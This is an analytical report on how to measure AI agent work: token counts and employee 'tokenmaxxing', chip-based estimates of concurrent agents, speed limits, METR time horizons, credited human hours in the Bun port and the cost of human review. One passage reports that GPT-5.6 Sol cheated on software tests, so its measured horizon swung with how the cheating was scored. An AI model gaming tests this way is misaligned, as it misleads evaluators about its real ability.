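Researchers mostly rely on the same provider reports. Bai and colleagues took their counts from the usage data returned with each call, and *TokenCast* forecasts "provider-accounted" consumption. Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone with enough hardware can run one and count every token it produces.

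### When employers reward token use

People can also inflate token counts on purpose. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked colleagues by the tokens they consumed. The 60 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's calculation come from this period. Fortune (2026) reported that some employees had set agents to work for hours to raise their numbers, and that the leaderboard's creator took it down after its data got out. According to Exame's *Meta desistiu de medir funcionários pela quantidade de IA* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, Meta employees said colleagues had sent unnecessary prompts to raise their usage figures. By September 2026, Meta had removed references to AI use from its performance guidance and told engineers it would not judge their impact by token counts. The company says contribution was always the main criterion.

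"Tokenmaxxing", as employees called the practice, also occurred outside Meta. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* described a similar leaderboard at Microsoft, on which vice presidents who spent most of the day in meetings and rarely wrote code ranked among the top 20 users. Amazon told employees that token use would not count in their reviews, but some did not believe it. Fortune (2026), in a separate article on Amazon, connected the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

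Several companies have since changed course. ITPro's *From tokenmaxxing to valuemaxxing* (2026) reports that Amazon retired its leaderboard in May, and that Accenture capped routine use in June after usage of one internal tool grew 113-fold in ten weeks. *Beyond tokenmaxxing* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Uber's chief operating officer found it hard to link higher AI consumption to the number of useful features the company delivered.

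It is hard to say what share of any company's tokens came from tokenmaxxing, which means using tokens only to raise one's usage count. An exchange rate calibrated on agents trying to finish a task does not apply to those tokens. Growth figures also become unreliable, because a company's "AI workforce" may grow when it puts up a leaderboard of token use and shrink when it takes the leaderboard down.

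### Holding the model and the task fixed

Token counts work well enough for some purposes if the model, the settings and the task stay the same. With Smékal's typical spread, an average over 15 runs would usually fall within about 8 percent of the true average. A firm that repairs the same sort of fault every day could use such averages to plan its computing budget or compare two ways of writing instructions. It could also use unusually high counts to spot an agent that is repeating steps without making progress.

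The cost of an unfamiliar task can be roughly predicted after a trial run. Smékal used four tasks to learn how cost changes with effort and wording, then predicted costs for the fifth. Without any measurement of the fifth task, the typical error was 161 percent. One trial run at low effort, costing about 11 cents, reduced it to 36 percent. The method is useful for forecasting a bill, but somebody has to run each new task first, and it predicts token costs, not human hours.

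Token counts are a stable measure of work only if the instructions stay the same, and so does the software that decides how much history the agent rereads. Random differences between runs mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a new tokenizer, a higher default effort or a reward for token use shifts the counts for many tasks in the same direction.

Under these conditions, tokens can't be used to compare one developer's AI workforce with another's, or this year's agents with last year's if the model has changed. Tokens used for debugging also can't be added to tokens used for translation and converted into a number of workers, as a company-wide estimate would require. A firm that does hold the task fixed can simply count completed tasks. If its agents used 2 billion tokens to repair 1,000 similar faults last month, it can report the 1,000 repairs.

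## How many copies can run, and how fast

Forecasters of AI workforces often start from hardware instead of token records. They multiply the number of copies of a model that a stock of chips can run at once by the speed of each copy. Both numbers are hard to estimate, and an operator can often raise one only by lowering the other.

### From chips to agents

The simplest estimate counts only arithmetic. With the earlier rule of about two FLOP per active parameter for each token,

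agents = (FLOP per second × utilization) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per agent)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can in theory do 720 × 10^15 low-precision FLOP a second. At 30 percent utilization, the rack could run about 62,000 agents at 35 tokens a second each, using a model with 50 billion active parameters, the smallest size Epoch AI guessed for GPT-5.

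Memory usually lowers that number a lot. The chips have to hold all of the model's parameters, or weights, plus a KV cache for each agent, which stores intermediate results for the text in that agent's context. Epoch AI worked out the sizes for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and all the agents on a rack can share one copy. Each agent needs its own cache, which takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of context.

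A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that feeds the processors. After the model's weights are loaded, the rack has room for 46,000 agents with 8,000 tokens of context each. Coding agents often use much more context. At 262,000 tokens, each agent's cache takes about 9 gigabytes, so the rack has room for only 1,400.

Those 1,400 agents would also be slow. To write one more token for each of them, the chips must read the weights and every cache from memory. The rack can in theory read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through its full memory takes 23 milliseconds, which limits each agent to 43 tokens a second. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 benchmark runs on real systems, the best fit was 65 percent of theoretical speed for arithmetic but only 30 percent for memory. At 30 percent, each agent would get 13 tokens a second, and an operator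 who wanted 35 would have to run fewer than 500 agents.

Operators can recover some of this. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Operators can also move caches out of HBM into ordinary memory or onto solid-state drives, as SemiAnalysis describes, but unless they do this efficiently, agents have to wait for their context to load.

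Context length can change an estimate of how many copies could run worldwide more than any plausible error in the number of chips. Epoch AI calculated what all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6. The total was 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens per request, but 500 million with 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the chips could run about 570 million copies with the shorter input and 14 million with the longer one.

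### Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 and 2027

AI chips built with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, according to an October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Li and Bye (2026) explain the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They start from HBM because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They convert projected HBM shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. They count each uninterrupted model session as one agent.

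High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a reasonable starting point because four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the supply by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The number of agents per chip is much less certain. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model, which is 11 to 58 times their estimates for frontier models. NVIDIA has reported 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 chip on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li and Bye used that figure, they assumed about 33 million chips, and their range for frontier models is one to five agents per chip. Forecasts of "hundreds of millions of agents" and "billions of agents" may therefore differ because they assume different models, not different amounts of hardware.

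The estimate also counts every chip as running agents. AI companies need many of the chips for training and experiments, and in their revenue analysis, Li and Bye assume that only 20 percent of the computing power serves paying customers. At that share, the frontier range would be about 7 to 34 million agents. Some chips will also sit unused at first, since manufacturers can ship them before the data centers are ready.

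Capacity for running agents can grow faster than raw computing power because it depends so much on memory. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index that compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic. Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6 times.

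*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the combined capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1. Each simulated agent has 262,000 tokens already in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. On this workload, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, an older Nvidia chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the GB200 and GB300, made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73 percent of its capacity for agents.

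An estimate made by counting agents in mid-2025 and scaling the count by computing power would have been too low by a factor of about 1.8 a year later. But the index measures potential, and in a test on Kimi K3 the GB300's actual output was about half what the index predicted. NVIDIA's own results show a larger gain, with 41 times as many agents on a GB300 as on an H200, though a vendor has a strong incentive to tune its newest product for a benchmark.

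Epoch AI doesn't expect 4.6-fold growth to continue. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. The next upgrade, from Nvidia's GB300 to its VR200, should multiply capacity per chip by about 2.2 instead of eight.

### Speed per copy

A chip's capacity can go toward more copies or faster ones. Operators process many requests together, which is called batching, because a single pass through the weights can then produce a token for every copy on the rack. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI's idealized model gives the time in milliseconds to serve a batch of *B* copies as

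the larger of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B*

The first expression is the time for arithmetic. The second is the time for moving data. Almost all of its 869 milliseconds is time spent reading the weights, which takes as long for one copy as for a thousand.

| Copies on the rack | Tokens per second per copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
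| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 |
| 3,480 | 190 | 667,000 |

Running about 870 copies in a batch produces 580 times the total output of running one, though each copy loses a third of its speed. Beyond that number, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so each added copy slows the others without raising total output. Real systems are slower at every batch size, partly because of a fixed delay that Epoch AI estimates at 5 milliseconds per token.

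The rack can't run the number of copies in the bottom row of this table at the speed in the top row. Running 3,480 copies at 1,150 tokens a second each would require 4 million tokens a second, six times what the rack can produce. Combining the largest published agent count with the fastest published serving speed overstates output in the same way.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, avoids this in its benchmark by setting a minimum speed and then counting how many agents a system can run without falling below it. At launch, the minimum speeds for DeepSeek V4 Pro were 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, which the firm based on services that providers were already selling.

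How these speeds compare with a person's depends on the exchange rate between tokens and human hours. The table below uses two rates from earlier: 30,400 tokens an hour, which is Epoch AI's figure for the speed of thought, and 340,000 tokens an hour, which Epoch's estimate for OpenAI implies.

| Tokens per second | Times human speed at 30,400 tokens per hour | Times human speed at 340,000 tokens per hour |
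|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 7 | 0.6 |
| 180 | 21 | 1.9 |
| 1,500 | 178 | 16 |

At 60 tokens a second, a model writes seven times as fast as a person thinks, but if it uses 340,000 tokens to do an hour's worth of human work, it takes about 94 minutes. The larger multiples that people quote for AI thinking speed usually come from word rates, which measure how fast the text appears. A model that writes ten times as much to reach the same answer loses most of that speed advantage.

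The last row comes from specialized hardware. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay on gwern.net, cites a test in which Cerebras chips ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second. Most forecasts of AI workers involve much larger models. The essay argues that speeds are still far from any physical limit, and that a program which took 1.5 seconds to generate might one day take 10 milliseconds with smaller models, purpose-built chips and more compact programming languages. This is a guess that assumes all the improvements would work together, and nobody has built such a system.

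An older blog post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, put the limit for ordinary chips at about 50 sequential tokens a second. A large matrix multiplication that uses the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds, and a typical large model needs about 200 of them in sequence for each token, which takes about 20 milliseconds. Providers have since exceeded 50 tokens a second, but the post's distinction between sequential and parallel tokens still holds. A model must finish each token in a reply before starting the next, but it can work on thousands of separate replies at once. Forecasts of many copies running at high speed tend to assume new hardware, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does for its million copies at 50 times human speed.

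### One fast copy or ten slower ones

Multiplying copies by speed treats one copy at ten times human speed as equal to ten copies at human speed. Suppose a job has 40 steps that each take a person an hour. If the steps are independent, such as translating 40 unrelated letters, the fast copy and the ten slower ones both finish in four hours. If each step needs the result of the one before, as in a long proof, the fast copy still takes four hours, but the ten slower copies take 40 because only one of them can work at a time.

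Most jobs are somewhere in between. If four of the 40 steps form a chain that must be done in order and the other 36 are independent, one slow copy can do the chain while the other nine do the rest, and they all finish in four hours. If 20 steps form a chain, the ten copies need 20 hours. Ten copies can match one copy running ten times as fast only if the longest chain is no more than a tenth of the work. For a million copies to match one running a million times as fast, the chain could be no more than a millionth of the work.

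Extra copies can also attempt the same step in different ways, and the operator can keep the best result. This helps when good answers are easy to recognize. Drawing on experiments with groups of agents, Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the group grows.

### Waiting for tools

An agent also spends time waiting for its tools. Tom's Hardware's *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* describes a coding agent's tools, which read files, query databases, build programs and run tests. These tools run on ordinary processors, so a faster AI chip doesn't speed them up.

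Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which tools and experiments take six and the model's thinking takes four. If thinking becomes *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ *s*)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this relation as Amdahl's law.

| Thinking speed-up | Hours for the job | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 1 |
| 2 times | 8 | 1.25 |
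| 10 times | 6.4 | 1.56 |
| 50 times | 6.08 | 1.64 |
| infinite | 6 | 1.67 |

Even infinitely fast thinking makes the job only about 1.7 times as fast. Increasing thinking speed from 10 times to 50 times the original saves 19 minutes. At that point, faster tests would help more, since halving the time for tools would save three hours.

The 60 percent is an assumption, and the real share varies with the work. An agent writing an essay hardly waits, while one training a model to test an idea may wait for days. Using desktop software is also slow. 01.me cites research in which agents clicking through menus took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as their tasks required, which added to both their waiting and their thinking.

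Ten slow copies can also finish sooner than one fast copy when the work involves waiting. Suppose each of 40 independent tasks needs an hour of thinking at human speed and then an hour-long test. A copy at ten times human speed takes 44 hours if it finishes each task before starting the next. Ten copies at human speed take eight hours if there are enough processors to run ten tests at once. But the fast copy needs only about five hours if it can start new tasks while earlier tests run. The faster arrangement therefore depends on how software schedules the work, which figures for copies and speed don't include.

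### Nights, weekends and double counting

A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so an agent that never stops runs 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee works. Li and Bye use this ratio to convert their agents into the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, or 8 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They compare only hours, noting separately that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies.

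Speed is a separate multiplier, and a full calculation uses each one once:

workers = agents × (tokens per second × 3,600 ÷ tokens per human hour) × (hours run per week ÷ 40)

If an hour of human work equals 340,000 tokens, an agent that writes 60 tokens a second works at about 0.64 times human speed. Running without a break, it works 4.2 times the hours of a full-time worker, so 1,000 such agents equal about 2,700 full-time workers. If the agents spend 60 percent of their time waiting for tools and write nothing while they wait, the number falls to about 1,100.

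A token total gives the same answer by a shorter route. Without waiting, the 1,000 agents write 36 billion tokens a week, which at 13.6 million tokens per 40-hour week is again about 2,700 workers. The total already reflects how many agents there are, how fast they write and how long they run. Multiplying the 2,700 by 4.2 because AI never sleeps would therefore count the extra hours twice and give 11,000. Multiplying again by seven because AI thinks seven times as fast as a person would also count speed twice and give 78,000.

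Comparisons of finished work can also lead people to count nights and weekends twice. Suppose an agent does three hours of human work for every hour it runs. In a week of continuous running, it does 504 hours of human work, which would take an employee working 40 hours a week 12.6 weeks. A company could truthfully say that the agent did the work 12.6 times as fast. That figure already includes nights and weekends, so anyone who took it as the agent's hourly speed and multiplied by 4.2 to account for them would credit one agent with the work of 53 people instead of 12.6.

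Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI divides the tokens from a 24-hour day by the tokens for an eight-hour workday, so it accounts for AI running around the clock. Li and Bye's figure of 33 to 171 million is a count of sessions, with no adjustment for running overnight. To compare the two directly, one would have to multiply the number of sessions by the hours they run and by their speed on real tasks, measured with waiting time included.

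## Crediting AI with the hours a person would have needed

Credited hours avoid the instability of token counts because they depend only on which tasks the AI finished and how long a person would have taken. If a firm's agents repaired 1,000 similar faults in a month and its engineers need two hours for each such repair, the firm can credit the agents with 2,000 hours, a month's work for 11 or 12 full-time employees.

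The method replaces the exchange rate with another uncertain number, the time a person would need. The firm in the example can estimate that time from its own records. Most tasks people give AI have no such records, so someone has to time workers, ask experts or get a rough estimate from a model.

### Timing people, asking experts and asking the model

METR has timed people more carefully than most. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) drew on over 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. These attempts covered 148 of 169 tasks, and researchers estimated the times for the other 21. The workers were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a script from a list of four file names, took seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding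 up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours.

The measured times depend on which attempts the researchers counted and how they averaged them. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the researchers left the failures out of the times. METR (2026), a note on the method's limits by one of the paper's main authors, says that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It also says that the times would be longer if a failed five-hour attempt counted as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. The researchers combined the successful times using the geometric mean. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. That is 25 percent higher, which the note says is about the usual difference. The geometric mean suits a study of trends, but the ordinary average is better for adding up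 credited hours because it reflects what an employer pays for.

Asking experts how long a task takes is cheaper. GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, relies on experts' recollections of how long the tasks took them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that a person would have needed four years, which is about 10 hours per fix at 2,088 hours a year. That is believable for someone working through unfamiliar code, but it rests on one engineer's estimate, and no person did the work.

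Having a model guess the hours takes even less effort, and companies can do it for millions of conversations. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) used a model to read records of Codex, the company's coding agent, and estimate how long each request would have taken a person. In May 2026, 80.6 percent of sampled individual users made at least one request that the model estimated at over 30 minutes of human work. The share was 70.2 percent for over an hour and 25.6 percent for over eight hours. OpenAI calls these thresholds "directional rather than exact".

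Even if the thresholds were exact, the shares could not be converted into hours, because a user who made one nine-hour request and 200 trivial ones counts the same as a user who delegated nine-hour jobs all month. The shares also describe what people asked Codex to do, whether or not it succeeded.

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, asked Claude to estimate, for each of a million conversations from November 2025, how long the task would have taken a person without AI and how long it took the user with AI. The estimates averaged 3.1 hours and 15.4 minutes, a ratio of about 12, but both are guesses by the same model. Claude also judged that in 12 percent of cases the user could not have done the task alone, so the 3.1-hour average includes the time of hypothetical professionals whom the user might never have hired.

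Appel and colleagues report that Claude's time estimates correlate with the actual time people spent on software engineering tasks, and they describe their measures as directionally accurate. A correlation only shows that the estimates tend to rise with the real times. A model that estimated three times the true length of every task would have a perfect correlation, but it would triple the credited hours and any count of workers based on them. The error would have little effect on a comparison between two months, because it would be present in both. The check was also limited to software tasks, and only about a third of the Claude conversations were about computing or mathematics.

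METR also compared two estimates of the human effort behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about how long their improvements had taken, and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are estimates, and METR stresses that the result is very uncertain.

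The interviews also showed that most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed, which a list of finished work would leave out. An estimate of how long it takes to type in a successful idea will therefore be much lower than an estimate of how long it takes to find it.

### Which person

The hours credited to an AI depend on whose time is counted. Kwa and colleagues report that when METR tried its method on a small set of issues from its own code repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the maintainers did. If a maintainer fixes an issue in one hour, an AI that fixes it could be credited with one hour or as many as 18.

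Both figures are valid. The contractors took longer because they had to learn their way around the code, while the maintainers already knew where to look. A company that would otherwise hire a freelancer should credit the AI with the freelancer's time. If a maintainer would otherwise have fixed the issue, the AI has saved only the maintainer's time, which is an hour at most.

The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* accordingly advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little background. Engineers at AI companies would probably be faster than METR's workers even without any background, so an "automated researcher" counted using METR's times at such a company would represent someone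 slower than its own employees.

The choice of person can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the length of task that AI could do doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. The SWE-bench times were estimates for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. The researchers suspect that these estimates understate a contractor's time mostly on the easy tasks, which would make the trend look steeper.

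### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. To find it, METR has a model attempt many tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

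The horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR says explicitly that it is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. Anthropic writes that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could "work for" at least 16 hours, which is easy to mistake for a running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might spend only an afternoon on a task that would take a person 16 hours.

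Nor does a 16-hour horizon mean that each run produces 16 hours of human work. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. Suppose that a model has a 16-hour horizon and that its 80 percent horizon is five times shorter, which makes β about 0.86. If each success earns the full human time and each failure earns nothing, the average run is worth the following:

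| Human time for the task | Chance of success | Credited hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 92% | 0.92 |
| 3.2 hours | 80% | 2.6 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 8 |

A firm with mostly one-hour tasks will get a little under an hour of credited work from each run, however long the horizon is. Even at 16 hours, the average credited work per run is eight hours.

A model with a short time horizon can still be credited with an enormous number of hours. A thousand one-hour math problems would take a person a thousand hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of a model could do them in parallel. METR's long tasks are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes the next problem. The time horizon therefore measures how long a piece of connected work a model can manage, while total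 credited hours depend mostly on how many suitable tasks it is given.

Horizons are also specific to the kind of task that METR measured. Its follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If that ratio still held, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have one of about 10 to 24 minutes for visual computer use. The time a task takes a person also may not always predict how hard it is for a model. METR's note mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between models' success on freelance programming jobs and what the jobs paid, which ought to follow engineers' hours fairly closely.

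The longest horizons are the least certain. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat.

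METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer measurements. One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation of AI models, and METR's staff did not consider any of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI is credited with no hours for a useless design, however long a person would have spent on a good one.

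Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own AI use to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart implies. METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly. It has found that tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring are easier for models than most office work, so a time horizon measured on one cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

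### Two hours, eight hours and longer

The number of human hours equivalent to one agent hour also depends on how much time both have. In 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems on which people and agents can keep improving their scores. The agents did better than human experts when both had two hours, but worse when both had longer.

The conversion rate between agent hours and expert hours can depend on how long the agent runs. Suppose an agent takes two hours to reach a result that takes an expert four hours, and then makes no further progress. Each agent hour is worth two expert hours if measured after two hours, but only half an expert hour if measured after eight. Both ratios are correct, so people could cite whichever one supports their view of the agent.

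The 2024 agents are long out of date, but METR found a similar pattern with newer models in the NanoGPT speedrun, where it compared spending instead of time. Agents produced more improvement than people on small budgets and less on large ones. The models started from a record that contributors had already improved many times. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. At 16 hours per percent, these gains count as about 16 and 24 credited hours.

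Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The two tests cover the same kind of work but give very different estimates of human hours. Making a program 4 times as fast equals about 139 successive gains of 1 percent. At the speedrun's rate of 16 hours each, this would take a person more than 2,200 hours, or over a year of full-time work, instead of an afternoon or a day. The difference comes largely from the starting code. The first improvements to a program nobody has tuned are easy, and the speedrun's contributors had made those long ago. Anthropic warns that the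 speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training.

It is also unclear how many hours to credit for a result that no person has reached. If every fourfold gain took four to eight hours, a 52-fold gain would take about 11 to 23. Later gains are usually harder, so a researcher might need much longer or never get there. The same problem arises in an AI safety experiment that Anthropic describes, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of a performance gap in roughly a week, and Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time. One can credit the agents' result with more than two person-weeks, but any larger number would require guessing how much progress the researchers would have made if they had continued.

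### The port of Bun

The largest published project of this kind is the port of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he is not a neutral witness. The port ran from May 3 to May 14, 2026, and he published his account in July.

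Sumner began with about three hours of discussion with Claude, which produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, he had agents translate all 1,448, with two other agents reviewing each change. The first complete translation did not compile, so further rounds of agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. In 11 days, about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents running at a time, ported 535,496 lines of code and got them to pass Bun's whole test suite on six platforms. Sumner supervised throughout. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed.

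Few large projects suit credited hours so well. The old program defined what the new one should do, and a test suite with over a million checks could confirm most of it. What is missing is a human time, because nobody has ported Bun by hand. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. The table compares his figure with others that one could calculate for the same project, using 2,088 hours per person-year:

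| Basis | Calculation | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Sumner's estimate | 3 engineers × 1 year | 3 |
| His estimate with a typical overrun | 3 × 2 to 2.7 | 6 to 8 |
| Tokens written, at GPT-5's rates on METR tasks | 690 million ÷ 100,000 to 1 million per hour | 0.3 to 3.3 |
| Tokens written, at the speed of thought | 690 million ÷ 30,400 per hour | 11 |
| All tokens, including text the agents reread | 78.6 billion ÷ 340,000 per hour | 111 |

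The overrun in the second row comes from *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, where Gergely writes that a rewrite planned for nine months tends to take 18 months with luck and can take more than two years. Much of that delay comes from new features developers add to the old program in the meantime. Sumner's one-year estimate already assumes that his team would have stopped adding features, so doubling it may be too much.

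His estimate of three person-years also implies that each engineer would port about 680 lines per working day and get them to pass the tests. That may be possible for someone translating familiar code almost line by line. At 200 lines a day, the port would take about 10 person-years. METR's results with contractors suggest that people new to Bun would be slower still, but multiplying three years by 5 to 18 would overstate the time needed, because anyone who spent a year on the code would no longer be new to it.

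The token figures are less useful because the GPT-5 rates describe a different model doing much smaller tasks, and the 690 million tokens include reviews and abandoned versions. The last row repeats the error of dividing a total that includes much reread text by a rate for written text. A reasonable estimate for the port is perhaps 3 to 10 person-years for people who knew the code, and a more exact number would be misleading.

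Engineers could not have fit those person-years of work on the port into 11 days. Three person-years are 783 working days, so about 71 engineers would have had to work all 11 days, and Brooks would have expected them to spend much of that time getting in each other's way. The agents got in each other's way too, and two minutes into the main run some were using commands that disturbed other agents' unfinished work. Sumner forbade those commands and spread the agents over four copies of the code. Coordinating the agents therefore took some effort, but Sumner could fix the problem by changing their instructions, without retraining anyone.

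### Work nobody would have paid for

Sumner says of the three person-years, "We never would've done that." The realistic alternative was to keep the old program and keep fixing its bugs. Three person-years may be a fair estimate of the size of the job, but the port did not save that much labor, because nobody was going to do the work otherwise.

The port was worth less to the team than three person-years and a year of new features, because they would not have given those up for it. It was presumably worth at least what they did give up, which was much of one engineer's time for 11 days and a great many tokens. Crediting the AI with the full three years therefore counts more labor than the team was willing to spend on the port. To estimate replaced labor, one would have to count the hours the team would otherwise have spent on memory bugs, including future ones, and subtract the time they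 spent supervising the port and repairing its faults. The first release in Rust fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version, so the saving could be considerable, but Sumner does not estimate it in hours.

The chart that the small software firm's agent made was a smaller example of the same problem. Anthropic presents its 800 fixes as work that would not have happened without Claude, so the four years credited to them did not shorten anyone's schedule either. In the conversations that Appel and colleagues studied, 46 percent of use was for work, 35 percent was personal and 19 percent was coursework. Hardly anyone would have paid a professional to spend 3.1 hours on the personal tasks or coursework.

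As AI gets cheaper, people use it for more jobs that would not have been worth a person's time. The hours credited to AI can then grow very quickly while the labor saved hardly changes. One remedy is to ask only about work that would have been done without AI. Anthropic did this in March 2026, when it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much as without AI, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

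The extra work still has value even when it is left out. Claude's 800 fixes cut errors a thousandfold, which matters to the customers who used to run into them. That drop can be measured directly, and it is a better measure of what the fixes achieved than the four years of work that nobody would have done.

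## Error rates, reliability and the cost of human review

Credited hours count only the tasks an AI got right, but people have to spend time finding out which those are. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours, an agent gets it right with probability *p*, and a person needs *r* hours to check the result. If the result is wrong, the person does the task by hand. The expected human time is

*r* + (1 − *p*)*H*

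Without the agent the person would have spent *H* hours, so the expected saving is

*H* − *r* − (1 − *p*)*H* = *pH* − *r*

The term *pH* is the number of hours credited per task. If a four-hour task takes a person an hour to check and the agent gets it right half the time, the agent is credited with an average of two hours per task and saves the person one. At 1,000 such tasks a month, the credited hours equal the work of 11 or 12 full-time employees, but the hours saved equal the work of fewer than six.

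The saving is zero when *p* equals *r* ÷ *H*, so in this example the agent has to succeed more than a quarter of the time to be worth using. Checking also limits the gain, because a person who spends an hour on each result can complete at most four times as many tasks as before, even if the agent never fails. A better model can bring the person closer to that limit, but raising it requires faster checking.

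The formula leaves out the time people spend instructing and steering the agent. It also counts failed work as worthless, but a person can often repair a bad result faster than they could redo the task, which makes the saving larger than the formula suggests.

### Errors that get past the reviewer

Reviewers miss things. If they miss a share *m* of the wrong results, and each miss later costs people *D* hours, the saving becomes

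*pH* − *r* − (1 − *p*)*m*(*D* − *H*)

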